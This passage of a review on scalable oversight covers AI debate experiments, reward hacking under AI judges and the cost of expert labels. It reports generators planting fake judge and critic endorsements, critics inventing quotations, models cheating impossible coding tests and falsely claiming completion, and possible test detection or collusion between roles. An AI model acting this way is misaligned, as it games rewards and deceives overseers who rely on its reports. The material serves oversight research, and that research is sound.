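| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In the original study, debate beat the proposer's unopposed defence by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and made no real difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing on code fell from 14 points to about 7. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more incorrect solutions. In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of incorrect solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points.

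The follow-up counts five gains in eight pairings, but one of them depends on the baseline. On maths, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after reading the proposer's defence. It scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, so the debate avoided the harm done by the defence but did not improve on showing the solution alone.

Two conditions separated the successful pairings from the others in the original study:

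- **The critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions.** In the two unsuccessful pairings, critic and judge were about equally good, so the judge had little to gain from the critic's opinion.
- **The judge checked what the critic said.** In the successful pairings, judges worked through the problem themselves in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. It mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead.

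Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough on its own. Elasky and colleagues treat them as a hypothesis, since five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They suggest developers test for both before using debate to label outputs.

The critic's first message provided nearly all of the benefit. In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A critique might identify an input that makes a program fail, and once the judge has worked through that input, further argument adds little. Giving the judge a second consultant instead of a critic did not produce a similar gain on code, so extra computation alone does not explain the benefit.

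The judge's own contribution is less clear. After reading the critique, judges in the successful pairings scored within three points of the critic. On correct and incorrect solutions combined, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may largely have accepted the critic's verdict without checking it, even though it was prompted to check for itself.

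If so, the developer could get much the same labels by asking the critic directly. A separate judge would be more valuable if the critic might be dishonest, but these critics had no incentive to lie. For this reason, a commenter on the follow-up objected that the format was closer to "a scaffolded grader" than to an adversarial debate.

The commenter also worried that macro-F1 exaggerated the benefit, because a judge who guesses evenly scores higher on it than one who usually guesses "correct". Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, which showed smaller but still significant gains of 2.5 to 10.9 points in the same five pairings.

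### The missing comparison with an expert

Many of the positive results compare debate with consultancy, which is a weak baseline. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the model deliberately misleads its supervisor on half of the questions. The side the consultant argues for strongly affects accuracy. In Rahman and colleagues' study, participants' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the truth, but fell from 61% to 37% when the consultant argued for a falsehood.

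Suppose that people responded in the same way to an adviser who was right with probability m. Their accuracy would be

0.84m + 0.37(1 − m)

When m is above about 0.7, this exceeds the 70.1% that participants achieved with debate. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the consultant was right on 84% of the visible-text questions without images when it defended the answer it would have chosen itself. An ordinary, fallible adviser might therefore have matched or beaten debate on average accuracy.

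The calculation probably makes the adviser look better than it is, because the questions a good model gets wrong tend to be hard for the judge too. Average accuracy also doesn't show how often judges catch wrong answers. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, judges were about equally likely to accept the consultant's chosen answer whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also a few more of the right ones. Debate may therefore be useful even if it doesn't raise average accuracy, particularly when mistakes are rare but serious.

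None of these studies compares debate with direct expert labelling. Only Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues tested unaided judges with the full text that was hidden from judges in the debates, and those unaided judges were models. The human participants in the visible-text studies answered unaided first, but they were laypeople giving quick opinions, not experts who had researched the question. The two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues came a little closer because its judges could see the story, but in five minutes they could read only about a quarter of its 5,000 words.

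The researchers withheld the stories to imitate a gap between expert and judge, not because the stories were too long for judges to read. The stories averaged 6,300 tokens in Michael and colleagues' study and had a median length of about 7,000 in Khan and colleagues', less than 1% of a million. A person can read one in about 20 minutes. Withholding them was reasonable for the researchers' purposes, but it meant that neither study measured how much reading the story helps a judge.

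Debate could save far more time on longer material. Khan and colleagues' 900-word transcripts take less than four minutes to read, which saves the judge about a quarter of an hour compared with reading the story. Reading a million tokens takes 50 hours, and a 900-word transcript would save nearly all of that time. But longer documents may need longer debates. Michael and colleagues' debaters revealed 3.5% of each story on average, and 3.5% of a million tokens would take nearly two hours to read.

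Nobody has tested whether judges would stay as accurate with so much more left unread. A direct test would give two groups of experts ten hours per output. One group would read as much as it could, and the other would judge a debate. The test would then compare both groups' judgments with those of experts who had read everything.

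## Does debate give a better training signal than a lone judge?

A judge that is right about most of a model's outputs may make many more mistakes once the model has trained on the judge's verdicts, just as human labels go out of date during training. An experiment that collects one verdict per question can't detect this, so researchers have to train a model on the verdicts and see how its answers change.

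In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. When they trained with an AI judge in the main comparison, they used the correct answers only to measure how often the model and the judge were right.

### One step of training

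One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays two roles, generator and critic. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stays the same throughout training. For each problem:

1. The generator reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, solution and critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
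4. The generator's reward, r, is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − r.

If six verdicts favour the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more likely. To improve the generator, the algorithm compares several solutions to the same problem, each followed by a critique. To improve the critic, it compares several critiques of the same solution. Each role gets about half of the training data.

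The developer eventually keeps only the generator's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. Kenton and colleagues therefore accept that the critic may lie, as long as its attacks improve the generator's answers.

The study compared debate with a lone judge that saw no critique, and with verifiable rewards taken directly from the answer key. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The generator started slightly below this level but soon overtook it.

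### Two points higher, and no collapse

| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set |
|---|---|
| Lone judge | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues summarise the benefit as the share of the gap between the lone judge and the answer key that debate recovered:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

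The whole gap was less than five points, so recovering 45% of it meant a gain of only about two. The figures come from three runs with a lone judge, four with debate and only one with the answer key. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The difference after the peak matters more. With a lone judge, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, whereas accuracy under debate levelled off near its highest point. A developer with an answer key could stop the lone-judge run at peak accuracy and lose only two points, but a developer without one would see the reward rising and have no reason to stop.

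To measure the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers that the judge accepts. TN and FN are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers that it rejects. A made-up example with 75 correct and 25 incorrect answers shows why this is more informative than the judge's accuracy:

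| | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hacking | 65 of 75 | 8 of 25 | 0.73 | 82% | 0.53 |
| After hacking | 73 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 0.93 | 78% | 0.29 |

The generator's answers are no better after hacking, but its reward is 0.20 higher. The judge's accuracy falls by only four points because most answers are correct, while its MCC drops by almost half. In the real experiment, MCC fell steadily with a lone judge and stayed stable for much longer with debate.

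Debate training was less stable, so the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter. Also, only half of the data trained the generator. These differences complicate the comparison, because slower training could explain some of the delay before hacking appeared. It less obviously explains the higher peak. By about 40% of the way through the run, neither role was clearly improving against the other.

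### How the generator fooled the judge

In the lone-judge runs, the generator learned to add comments to its solutions that were written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One problem concerned a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. The boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, and at lunchtime a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed. The task was to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The generator assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch. Each of the first seven letters could be typed already or still waiting, which gave 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or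 the boss might deliver it after some of the waiting letters had been typed. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is 704. The generator then added that the critic "can't find flaws" and that the judge would find the solution easy to follow, and the judge accepted the solution.

With a real critic, the generator stopped writing such comments but still took shortcuts. In one debate, it claimed a minimum value that no permitted numbers could produce. The critic explained this in under 100 words, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the solution.

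Two simpler remedies failed. Kenton and colleagues had the judge pick the better of two solutions, as human raters usually do in RLHF, but the generator learned to exploit these comparisons even faster. Asking the generator to write its solutions in short numbered steps led to a lower peak and a faster decline.

They also instructed the generator to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction both with and without a critic, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to earn a reward. Debate again had the higher peak and a more reliable judge. Dishonesty acquired in earlier training might be much harder to remove, but the researchers did not test this. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a model with hidden aims could also use its two roles to cooperate against the judge.

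### Weaker judges need longer debates

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its evaluation to fewer than 50 words. It could hardly solve the problems itself, so it had to rely more on what the other model wrote. The generator exploited a lone judge very quickly. Adding a critique slowed this, and letting the generator reply slowed it further.

The weakened judge, given both a critique and a reply, trained a generator nearly as accurate as the one the standard judge trained with only a critique. The weakened judge's MCC was lower throughout but declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start.

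The reply did not help the standard judge, whose performance the critique had already protected. Similarly, judges in the study by Elasky and colleagues gained almost nothing from further rounds after one critique. A developer may therefore need longer debates only when the judge is much weaker than the model it supervises.

The messages did not become more honest. Critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Generators replied with accusations in bold and capital letters. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw both sides.

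### The critic can fool the judge too

In preliminary runs without a length limit, critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. The generator's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, with similar results. At 150 words the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though accuracy stayed stable.

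The critic has an advantage because it writes after seeing the solution, while the generator has to prepare for any attack. The critic's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training but rarely by the end, since it received more reward when the judge ruled against the generator. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

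A word limit also restricts honest criticism. An error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain, and a critic that can't explain it will do no better than one that missed it. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether by attacking the solution or supporting it. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise wrong solutions when rewarded directly for that. Either the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

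In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, solutions became more accurate even though the critic exploited the judge. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model played both roles on problems from MATH, a public set of competition questions. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In longer debates, the critic would first agree with the solution, then attack it in the final message, when the generator could no longer reply.

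Accuracy can rise even when the judge makes many mistakes, because training depends on which solutions score higher. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, it is wrong about most of the correct solutions, but they still score four times as high on average as the incorrect ones. If the critic won every time, all solutions would score close to zero and the generator would have nothing to learn from. This may be why accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

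The two experiments differed in several ways. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training, which they think led that experiment's researchers to limit its private reasoning to 768 tokens. DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models, and left more room for improvement. Critique length is another likely factor, since the Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens, or about 575 words, per message. Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time to find out which mattered.

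### Does the critic have to learn?

Training two roles together is slow and difficult. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether an ordinary prompted critic would work just as well, and it did not train any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each solution was correct after reading the arguments about it.

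The researchers then selected high-scoring solutions to imitate the effect of training. With "best-of-n" selection, they draw n solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keep the one with the highest score. If N solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the solution with rank k wins with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top one wins about 18% of the time instead of 2%. To imitate a trained critic, the researchers did the same with critiques but favoured those that lowered the judge's score. As selection becomes stronger, the process approaches

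max over solutions a of [min over critiques c of J(a, c)]

where J is the judge's score. The winning solution is the one that does best against its most damaging critique.

On programming problems, using a lone judge to select solutions raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. Adding an unselected critique reversed the drop in accuracy. It also reduced overfitting to the judge on formal mathematical proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on these tasks or on visual puzzles. A reply from the generator helped on programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on proofs.

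Stronger selection did help on some individual questions. One program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point on a branching network. A weak critique contained no case where the formula failed, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique included a network with a centre and two tips, where the formula gives 6 moves, and listed the correct answer as 4. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The program was wrong, but so was the critique's figure. The correct answer is 5, because it takes one move from the centre to reach the first tip, one to return and an average of three more to reach the other.

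In DeepMind's preliminary results, by contrast, debate did no better than a lone judge when the critic did not learn, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the generator and critic have to train together. The results may differ because DeepMind's generator could optimise for longer and across questions. Arcadia Alignment chose among at most 50 solutions to each question separately, so no trick could spread from one question to another. In DeepMind's full training runs, fake endorsements spread to nearly every solution. A fixed critic might handle a model's first attempts well but miss tricks that the model learns later.

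Arcadia Alignment describes its result as inconclusive. The main test used only 28 questions, the debaters had no private reasoning, and random variation could have hidden a small benefit from better critics. Generating the text cost about $500 per question, which limited how many questions and rounds the researchers could test.

When Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind trained on only a fifth of the problems, the generator's mathematical skill carried over less well to new problems, but its ability to convince the judge suffered much less. This suggests that tricks spread easily because a phrase that impresses the judge can work on two problems even when the method for solving one is useless for the other. A developer who relies on generalisation from a few labelled outputs also risks training a model that improves more at persuading the judge than at the task.

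### An earlier test with hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) had already shown that training debaters could help a judge. Two copies of Llama-3-8B debated questions about QuALITY stories, which they could read but the judge could not. Over two rounds, one argued for a correct answer and the other for an incorrect one, as assigned. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, trained on human verdicts from earlier debates.

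The debaters were trained with direct preference optimisation. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches, continued the debate from both, and was trained to favour the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was four percentage points more accurate after the debaters were trained. A consultant trained to persuade the same judge without an opponent also became more convincing, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

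After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. Consultants appeared to quote less, and nearly all the quotes in their second speeches repeated text from their first. The debaters' success also carried over much better than the consultants' to GPT-4o, a judge they had not trained against. Having an opponent therefore seems to have encouraged the model to find better evidence rather than exploit one judge's weaknesses.

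Most of the benefit of debate came from giving the judge evidence on both sides, and less came from having the debaters answer each other's points. Averaged over different stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after debate and 68% after hearing a single consultant. It was right 75% of the time after reading two consultants who had argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches.

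Arnesen and colleagues measured whether the judge chose the right answer, while DeepMind measured whether the generator produced it. DeepMind's measure is closer to what a developer needs, because the developer will use the generator without the debate. But the earlier experiment by Arnesen and colleagues is more relevant to outputs that nobody has time to read, because its judge couldn't read the stories.

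### What might carry over to long outputs

Kenton and colleagues want to use debate training on summaries of long documents and agent trajectories, but they tested it only on short mathematics problems. Their judge read the whole solution and sometimes solved the problem itself. A judge that read a million-token trajectory eight times for every attempt would process 8 million tokens to produce one reward. If the judge could rely on the debaters' quotations, it could read only those, as in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues.

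The word limit would be more restrictive on a long task. In 150 words, a critic could point to one forged test result in a trajectory, which the judge could look up, but would struggle to explain why 40 individually reasonable steps added up to a harmful action. In tasks without a definite answer, the judge would also find it harder to tell a sound objection from one that is merely persuasive.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes a failed attempt to train small Llama models in a more elaborate form of debate about long passages, using the QuALITY stories. In this form, called prover-estimator debate, one side splits a claim into parts and the other estimates the probability that each part is true. The estimates did not reliably improve, and the parts often had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou attribute this mainly to a mismatch between the theory's incentives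 and what training can teach. But their main prover hardly changed during training, their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the AI system that checked the final claims was unreliable. The failure shows that this kind of debate is hard to train at a small scale, but it is only weak evidence about larger models.

None of these experiments trained models on labels from human experts, so they can't show whether debate would beat direct expert labelling. Kenton and colleagues consider human judgement of million-token attempts "hopelessly impractical" as a fast source of rewards. They would instead have people design the rules of the debate and audit the results.

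An audit needs far fewer judgements than training does. Suppose that experts checked 300 outputs at one stage of training, and 75% were correct. The standard error would be

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 300) = 0.025

which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. At $2,000 per output, the check would cost $600,000, and the experts would have to repeat it on new outputs as the model changed. They would probably notice if accuracy collapsed, as it can with a lone judge, but 300 outputs would be too few to detect the two-point advantage that debate had at its peak.

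## When do scalable oversight methods become necessary?

In DeepMind's experiment, debate training beat a lone judge but was slow and hard to keep stable. A developer has no reason to take on that trouble if something simpler works. Three questions, asked in order, help to decide whether it does:

1. Can a program check the output?
2. If not, can the developer afford to have experts judge it?
3. If experts judge it, are they right when they have enough time?

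If a program can check the output, it can supply the reward. If experts are affordable and judge the output correctly, direct labelling is enough. If experts would judge correctly but the output is so long that having them read it all costs too much, AI assistance can reduce their reading time, and a few full readings by experts can show whether the assistance works. If experts are wrong even after reading everything, spending more on them won't help, and nobody can use their verdicts to test another method.

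The answers can differ for different properties of the same output. Suppose an agent spends a week rewriting a company's payment software:

| What the developer wants to know | Can a program check it? | Would experts with enough time be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new code pass the company's tests? | Yes | No need to ask them |
| Will other engineers find the code easy to maintain? | Only partly | Probably |
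| Did the agent open customer records it didn't need? | Partly, by searching the log | Probably, but they might have to read the whole log |
| Would a more capable successor behave as well when nobody is checking? | No | Unclear |

### Can a program check it?

Mechanical checking works best in mathematics. Every step of a formal proof is in a language that a proof checker can process, and the checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic.

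Mechanical checking is most valuable for proofs that hardly anyone could read in full. The human-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, runs to about 15,000 pages. A mechanical check of a proof this long could find mistakes that expert readers had missed.

Nobody has to read every line of a formal proof, but someone has to check that it proves the intended statement. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy

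xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ

when n is a whole number greater than 2. If the formal version covered only multiples of 4, the checker would happily accept a proof of that much weaker result, which Fermat himself could have proved. If it required n to be greater than 2 and also less than 3, no n would qualify, and the proof would be trivial.

A mathematician would spot either mistake quickly, because the statement fits on one line. The classification's statement takes longer to check, because every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, and the formal version has to define all of them correctly. A reviewer should also confirm that the proof adds no unproved assumptions. These checks require specialist knowledge, but far less reading than the proof itself.

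A checked proof settles whether a formal statement is true, but most long outputs have no specification as complete as a theorem. A test suite covers only the cases its author thought of, so passing it is useful evidence that a program works, not proof. The coding agents in *SpecBench* did better on the tests they could see than on hidden ones.

Some tasks also look more mechanical than they are. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI agent tries to provoke another model into misbehaving. A program can count how often the model misbehaves, but the agent decides which behaviours to look for, what situations to create, how to interpret the model's responses and how to present the results. A low count could therefore mean either that the model is safe or that the agent chose easy situations.

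### Can the developer afford experts?

When no program can decide whether an output is right, a developer has to consider the price of expert labels. Greenblatt's thousand labels at $2,000 each would cost $2 million, which a leading company could pay. Measuring how often a model is right takes fewer labels than training it, but the developer may need to repeat the measurement for many tasks and versions of the model. To save money, the developer could let an AI judge mark most of the outputs and use experts only to check the judge.

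Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, worked out when this reduces the number of human labels. Let θ be the share of outputs that are correct. The developer can estimate θ directly by having experts label a random sample. For a standard error of τ, this takes about

θ(1 − θ)/τ²

labels. Alternatively, an AI judge marks a very large number of outputs, and the experts measure two things about the judge: its sensitivity s, which is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and its false-positive rate α, which is the share of incorrect outputs it accepts. The share of all outputs that the judge accepts is then

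q = sθ + α(1 − θ), and so θ = (q − α)/(s − α)

For example, if the judge accepts 80% of outputs, and experts find that s is 0.95 and α is 0.2, the share of correct outputs is (0.80 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or 80%.

The experts can only estimate s and α from a limited number of labels, so the result is uncertain. Dividing by s − α magnifies this uncertainty, especially when the judge accepts wrong outputs almost as readily as right ones. Choi and colleagues compare the two approaches with a ratio η, the number of expert labels needed without the judge divided by the number needed with it:

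η = θ(1 − θ)(s − α)² / [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α))]²

The judge saves expert labels if η is above 1. The table compares two judges that each accept 95% of correct outputs. In both cases, 80% of outputs are correct and the developer wants a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

| | Accepts 20% of wrong outputs | Accepts 50% of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall accuracy | 92% | 86% |
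| η | 1.39 | 0.43 |
| Expert labels needed with the judge | 184 | 595 |
| Expert labels needed without it | 256 | 256 |

Using the first judge reduces the number of expert labels needed by 28%. The second judge is only six points less accurate, but using it requires more than twice as many expert labels as using no judge.

Even the saving of 28% is optimistic, because it depends on experts labelling the ideal mix of outputs. For the first judge, that mix is about 126 correct and 58 incorrect outputs, but nobody knows which outputs are incorrect before experts label them. If one in five is incorrect, experts would have to label about 290 to find 58 incorrect ones, which is more than the 256 they would need to label without a judge. If they instead labelled a random sample and accepted whatever mix it contained, they would need about 199 labels, a saving of 22%.

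The formula also leaves out the cost of running the judge. Choi and colleagues derive a second condition that includes it. For the first judge to save any money, an expert label would have to cost at least 77 times as much as one AI verdict. At $2,000 per expert label, the AI verdict could cost up to $26, so a judge that has to read a long record could still save money.

Choi and colleagues tested how often real judges would qualify by having eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairings. η was above 1 in only 6 pairings on MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions from many academic subjects, and in none on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images.

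The best pairing was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, where the judge was 89% accurate and η was 1.45. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, it was 84% accurate but η was only 0.25, so the developer would have needed four times as many expert labels as without the judge. GPT-5.5 had answered about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been about 80.5% accurate. A developer evaluating its strongest model is closer to this second situation, because it has no stronger model to act as judge.

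A simpler method saved labels without a judge. Choi and colleagues asked each model how confident it was in each answer, grouped the answers by confidence, and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was 2.46 percentage points. A simple random sample would have needed about 250 labels to do as well. The models were often badly overconfident, in one case by almost 60 points, but this didn't bias the estimate, because the method used the confidence figures only to group the answers. Sampling the same number from every group raised the error to 4.56 points, because a few groups contained most of the answers.

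These results are for multiple-choice questions with an answer key, so the numbers for research reports or agent trajectories could be quite different. They are also about estimating how often a model is right, which is much easier than training it. A developer who knows how often a judge makes mistakes can correct the average score but still doesn't know which outputs the judge got wrong, so in training the mistaken verdicts become rewards along with the correct ones.

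Training can also make the correction itself go out of date. Suppose a model learns to fool the first judge, so that α rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while the share of correct outputs stays at 80%. The judge now accepts 86% of outputs. A developer who still uses the old value of α will calculate

(0.86 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20) = 0.88

and conclude that the model has improved by eight points when it hasn't improved at all. The experts would have to measure the judge again with fresh labels at each stage of training.

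### Are experts right when they have time?

The affordability calculations assume that the experts' labels are correct, which is more reasonable for some questions than for others. In *FABLES*, readers of the same novel gave the same verdict on 91% of claims about it. In *LongRCA Bench*, students with complete records of failed agent runs agreed on the step where the failure began only about 40% of the time.

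Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that experts will often be wrong about some of the most important outputs, particularly research into whether AI systems are safe. They call a task fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as judging whether a photograph shows a bus, which people can do reliably even if they can't define exactly what a bus looks like. Others are hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement about them is systematically flawed. An example is deciding what a collection of experiments implies about the safety of a model that nobody has deployed yet.

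They argue that training on human feedback teaches a model to produce work that people approve of. If people make systematic mistakes about a kind of work, they will approve some outputs that are wrong, and the errors that survive training will be the ones people tend not to notice. Approval therefore doesn't show that the work is correct, and asking more experts doesn't help if they share the same mistake. The developer must then either train the model on easier tasks and rely on generalisation, or use scalable oversight to get better judgements of the hard ones.

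Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research may not get the chance to correct its mistakes as other sciences have. Science has progressed despite scientists' bad judgements, and later work often corrects them, particularly in fields where hypotheses are easy to test. Bowkis and colleagues discuss the luminiferous ether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 eventually led physicists to abandon it. In safety research, if a mistaken assessment leads a company to deploy a dangerous model, the harm could come before anyone finds the error.

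This reply is persuasive for assessments of very capable models, but it doesn't apply to most long outputs. If an agent writes a poor market analysis or an inefficient program, its users will probably find out, and the developer can use their complaints to improve the next version. Expert judgement needs to be right the first time only when mistakes would be very damaging or irreversible.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make errors that reviewers aren't used to looking for. For example, an agent testing whether another model is scheming might name its file "scheming_test.py". The model being tested could detect the test from the filename and behave well because of it. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. The volume of AI research makes the problem worse, because rushed reviewers will miss more errors. Eventually,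 an AI system may also rely on concepts that people can't understand.

There is already evidence that models misrepresent work they couldn't do. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of attempts. They also cite reports of models producing convincing but false mathematical proofs and overselling incomplete work, and say this behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder.

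The two percentages come from impossible tasks, so they don't measure how often models do this in ordinary work. The researchers could also catch the lies easily because they knew the tasks were impossible. The figures show that models will sometimes pass off a failure as a success, but not that careful experts would believe them. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. However, an expert reviewing a week of unfamiliar work may not know whether the task was possible.

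### What is left if experts are wrong

Generalisation requires an easier task to train on. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants a model to design experiments that reveal whether other models are honest. The developer could instead train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since anyone can check those predictions by running the tests. Both tasks require understanding what makes models behave honestly, so the skill might carry over.

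But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model will learn to predict the results of bad tests. The developer also needs to find out whether the skill carried over, which means judging the experiments the model designs, and people couldn't do that reliably to begin with. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict whether the skill will carry over without measuring it, or get better at judging the hard task, perhaps through scalable oversight.

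A more optimistic view is that training on an ever wider range of tasks with checkable answers will eventually make models good at everything else. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in connection with this idea. Models have become good at some tasks without checkable answers, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is easy to supervise, since people can tell whether they like a text, and that models probably learned it from human feedback or AI critiques. If so, their success at writing is weak evidence about how they will do on tasks where people give unreliable feedback.

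Scalable oversight has its own unsolved problems. Breaking a hard judgement into smaller ones may still leave some that experts get wrong, and nobody has a satisfactory way to combine pieces of evidence that might all be wrong at once. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that it may be more efficient to train the model on an easier task and use oversight only to check how well the skill carried over to the harder one. Checking needs only a sample of outputs, so an expensive oversight method would be more practical.

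Simpler ways of improving human judgement may also help. A developer could select and train its judges more carefully, or make agents point out the most important decisions in a long record. It could also use the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that such measures will be enough for the hardest tasks, but they are cheap compared with training two models to debate.

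Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI systems on research projects that people have already completed but that are too recent to be in the systems' training data. A developer could use the same projects to test its human experts before relying on them. The experts would see each project's plans and early results, then predict the results of the later experiments. If their predictions were better after five days of study than after one, the developer would have a reason to pay for the extra time. If five days made no difference and the predictions were still often wrong, the problem would not be a lack of reading time.

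### What AI companies do now

Companies have published few details of how they score long agent tasks during training. Geoffrey Irving discussed the question in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He co-wrote the original debate proposal and was until recently chief scientist of the AI Security Institute. He believes that since OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, companies have trained models not only on verifiable rewards but also on a model's judgments of task results. This was an informed guess, since he hadn't worked at an AI company during that period. He said that using a model as a judge works for somewhat fuzzier tasks but eventually breaks down.

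His account fits Leike's remark that Claude was doing most of Anthropic's transcript reading, and Kenton and colleagues' view that people can't judge million-token attempts fast enough to supply rewards. The simplest form of scalable oversight, in which an AI reads the output and gives an opinion, is therefore probably already in regular use. Debate and the other more elaborate methods still seem to be at the research stage.

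Irving also expects companies to keep paying for human data. He thinks they learn from customers' use of a model which kinds of task it does badly, then buy or generate examples of those tasks. By repeating this, they gradually extend training from tasks with checkable answers to fuzzier ones, which he thinks could take models a long way without any remarkable generalisation. If he is right, companies will keep using both expert labelling and AI judges for some time, with experts concentrating on whatever the models have recently been getting wrong.

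He regretted that he knew of no good public measurements of how quickly models are improving at tasks without checkable answers. Such measurements would help show when experts are about to fall behind, but making them would require reliable judgements of the same tasks.

### How early do the methods have to be ready?

Ordinary methods are arguably enough for now. The Anthropic researcher evhub wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", despite some known problems. Companies had trained those models largely with human feedback, AI feedback and verifiable rewards, and without debate. However, evhub remained very worried about future models. A general impression of how models behave is also weak evidence of what they do in the middle of very long tasks, whose outputs few people read in full.

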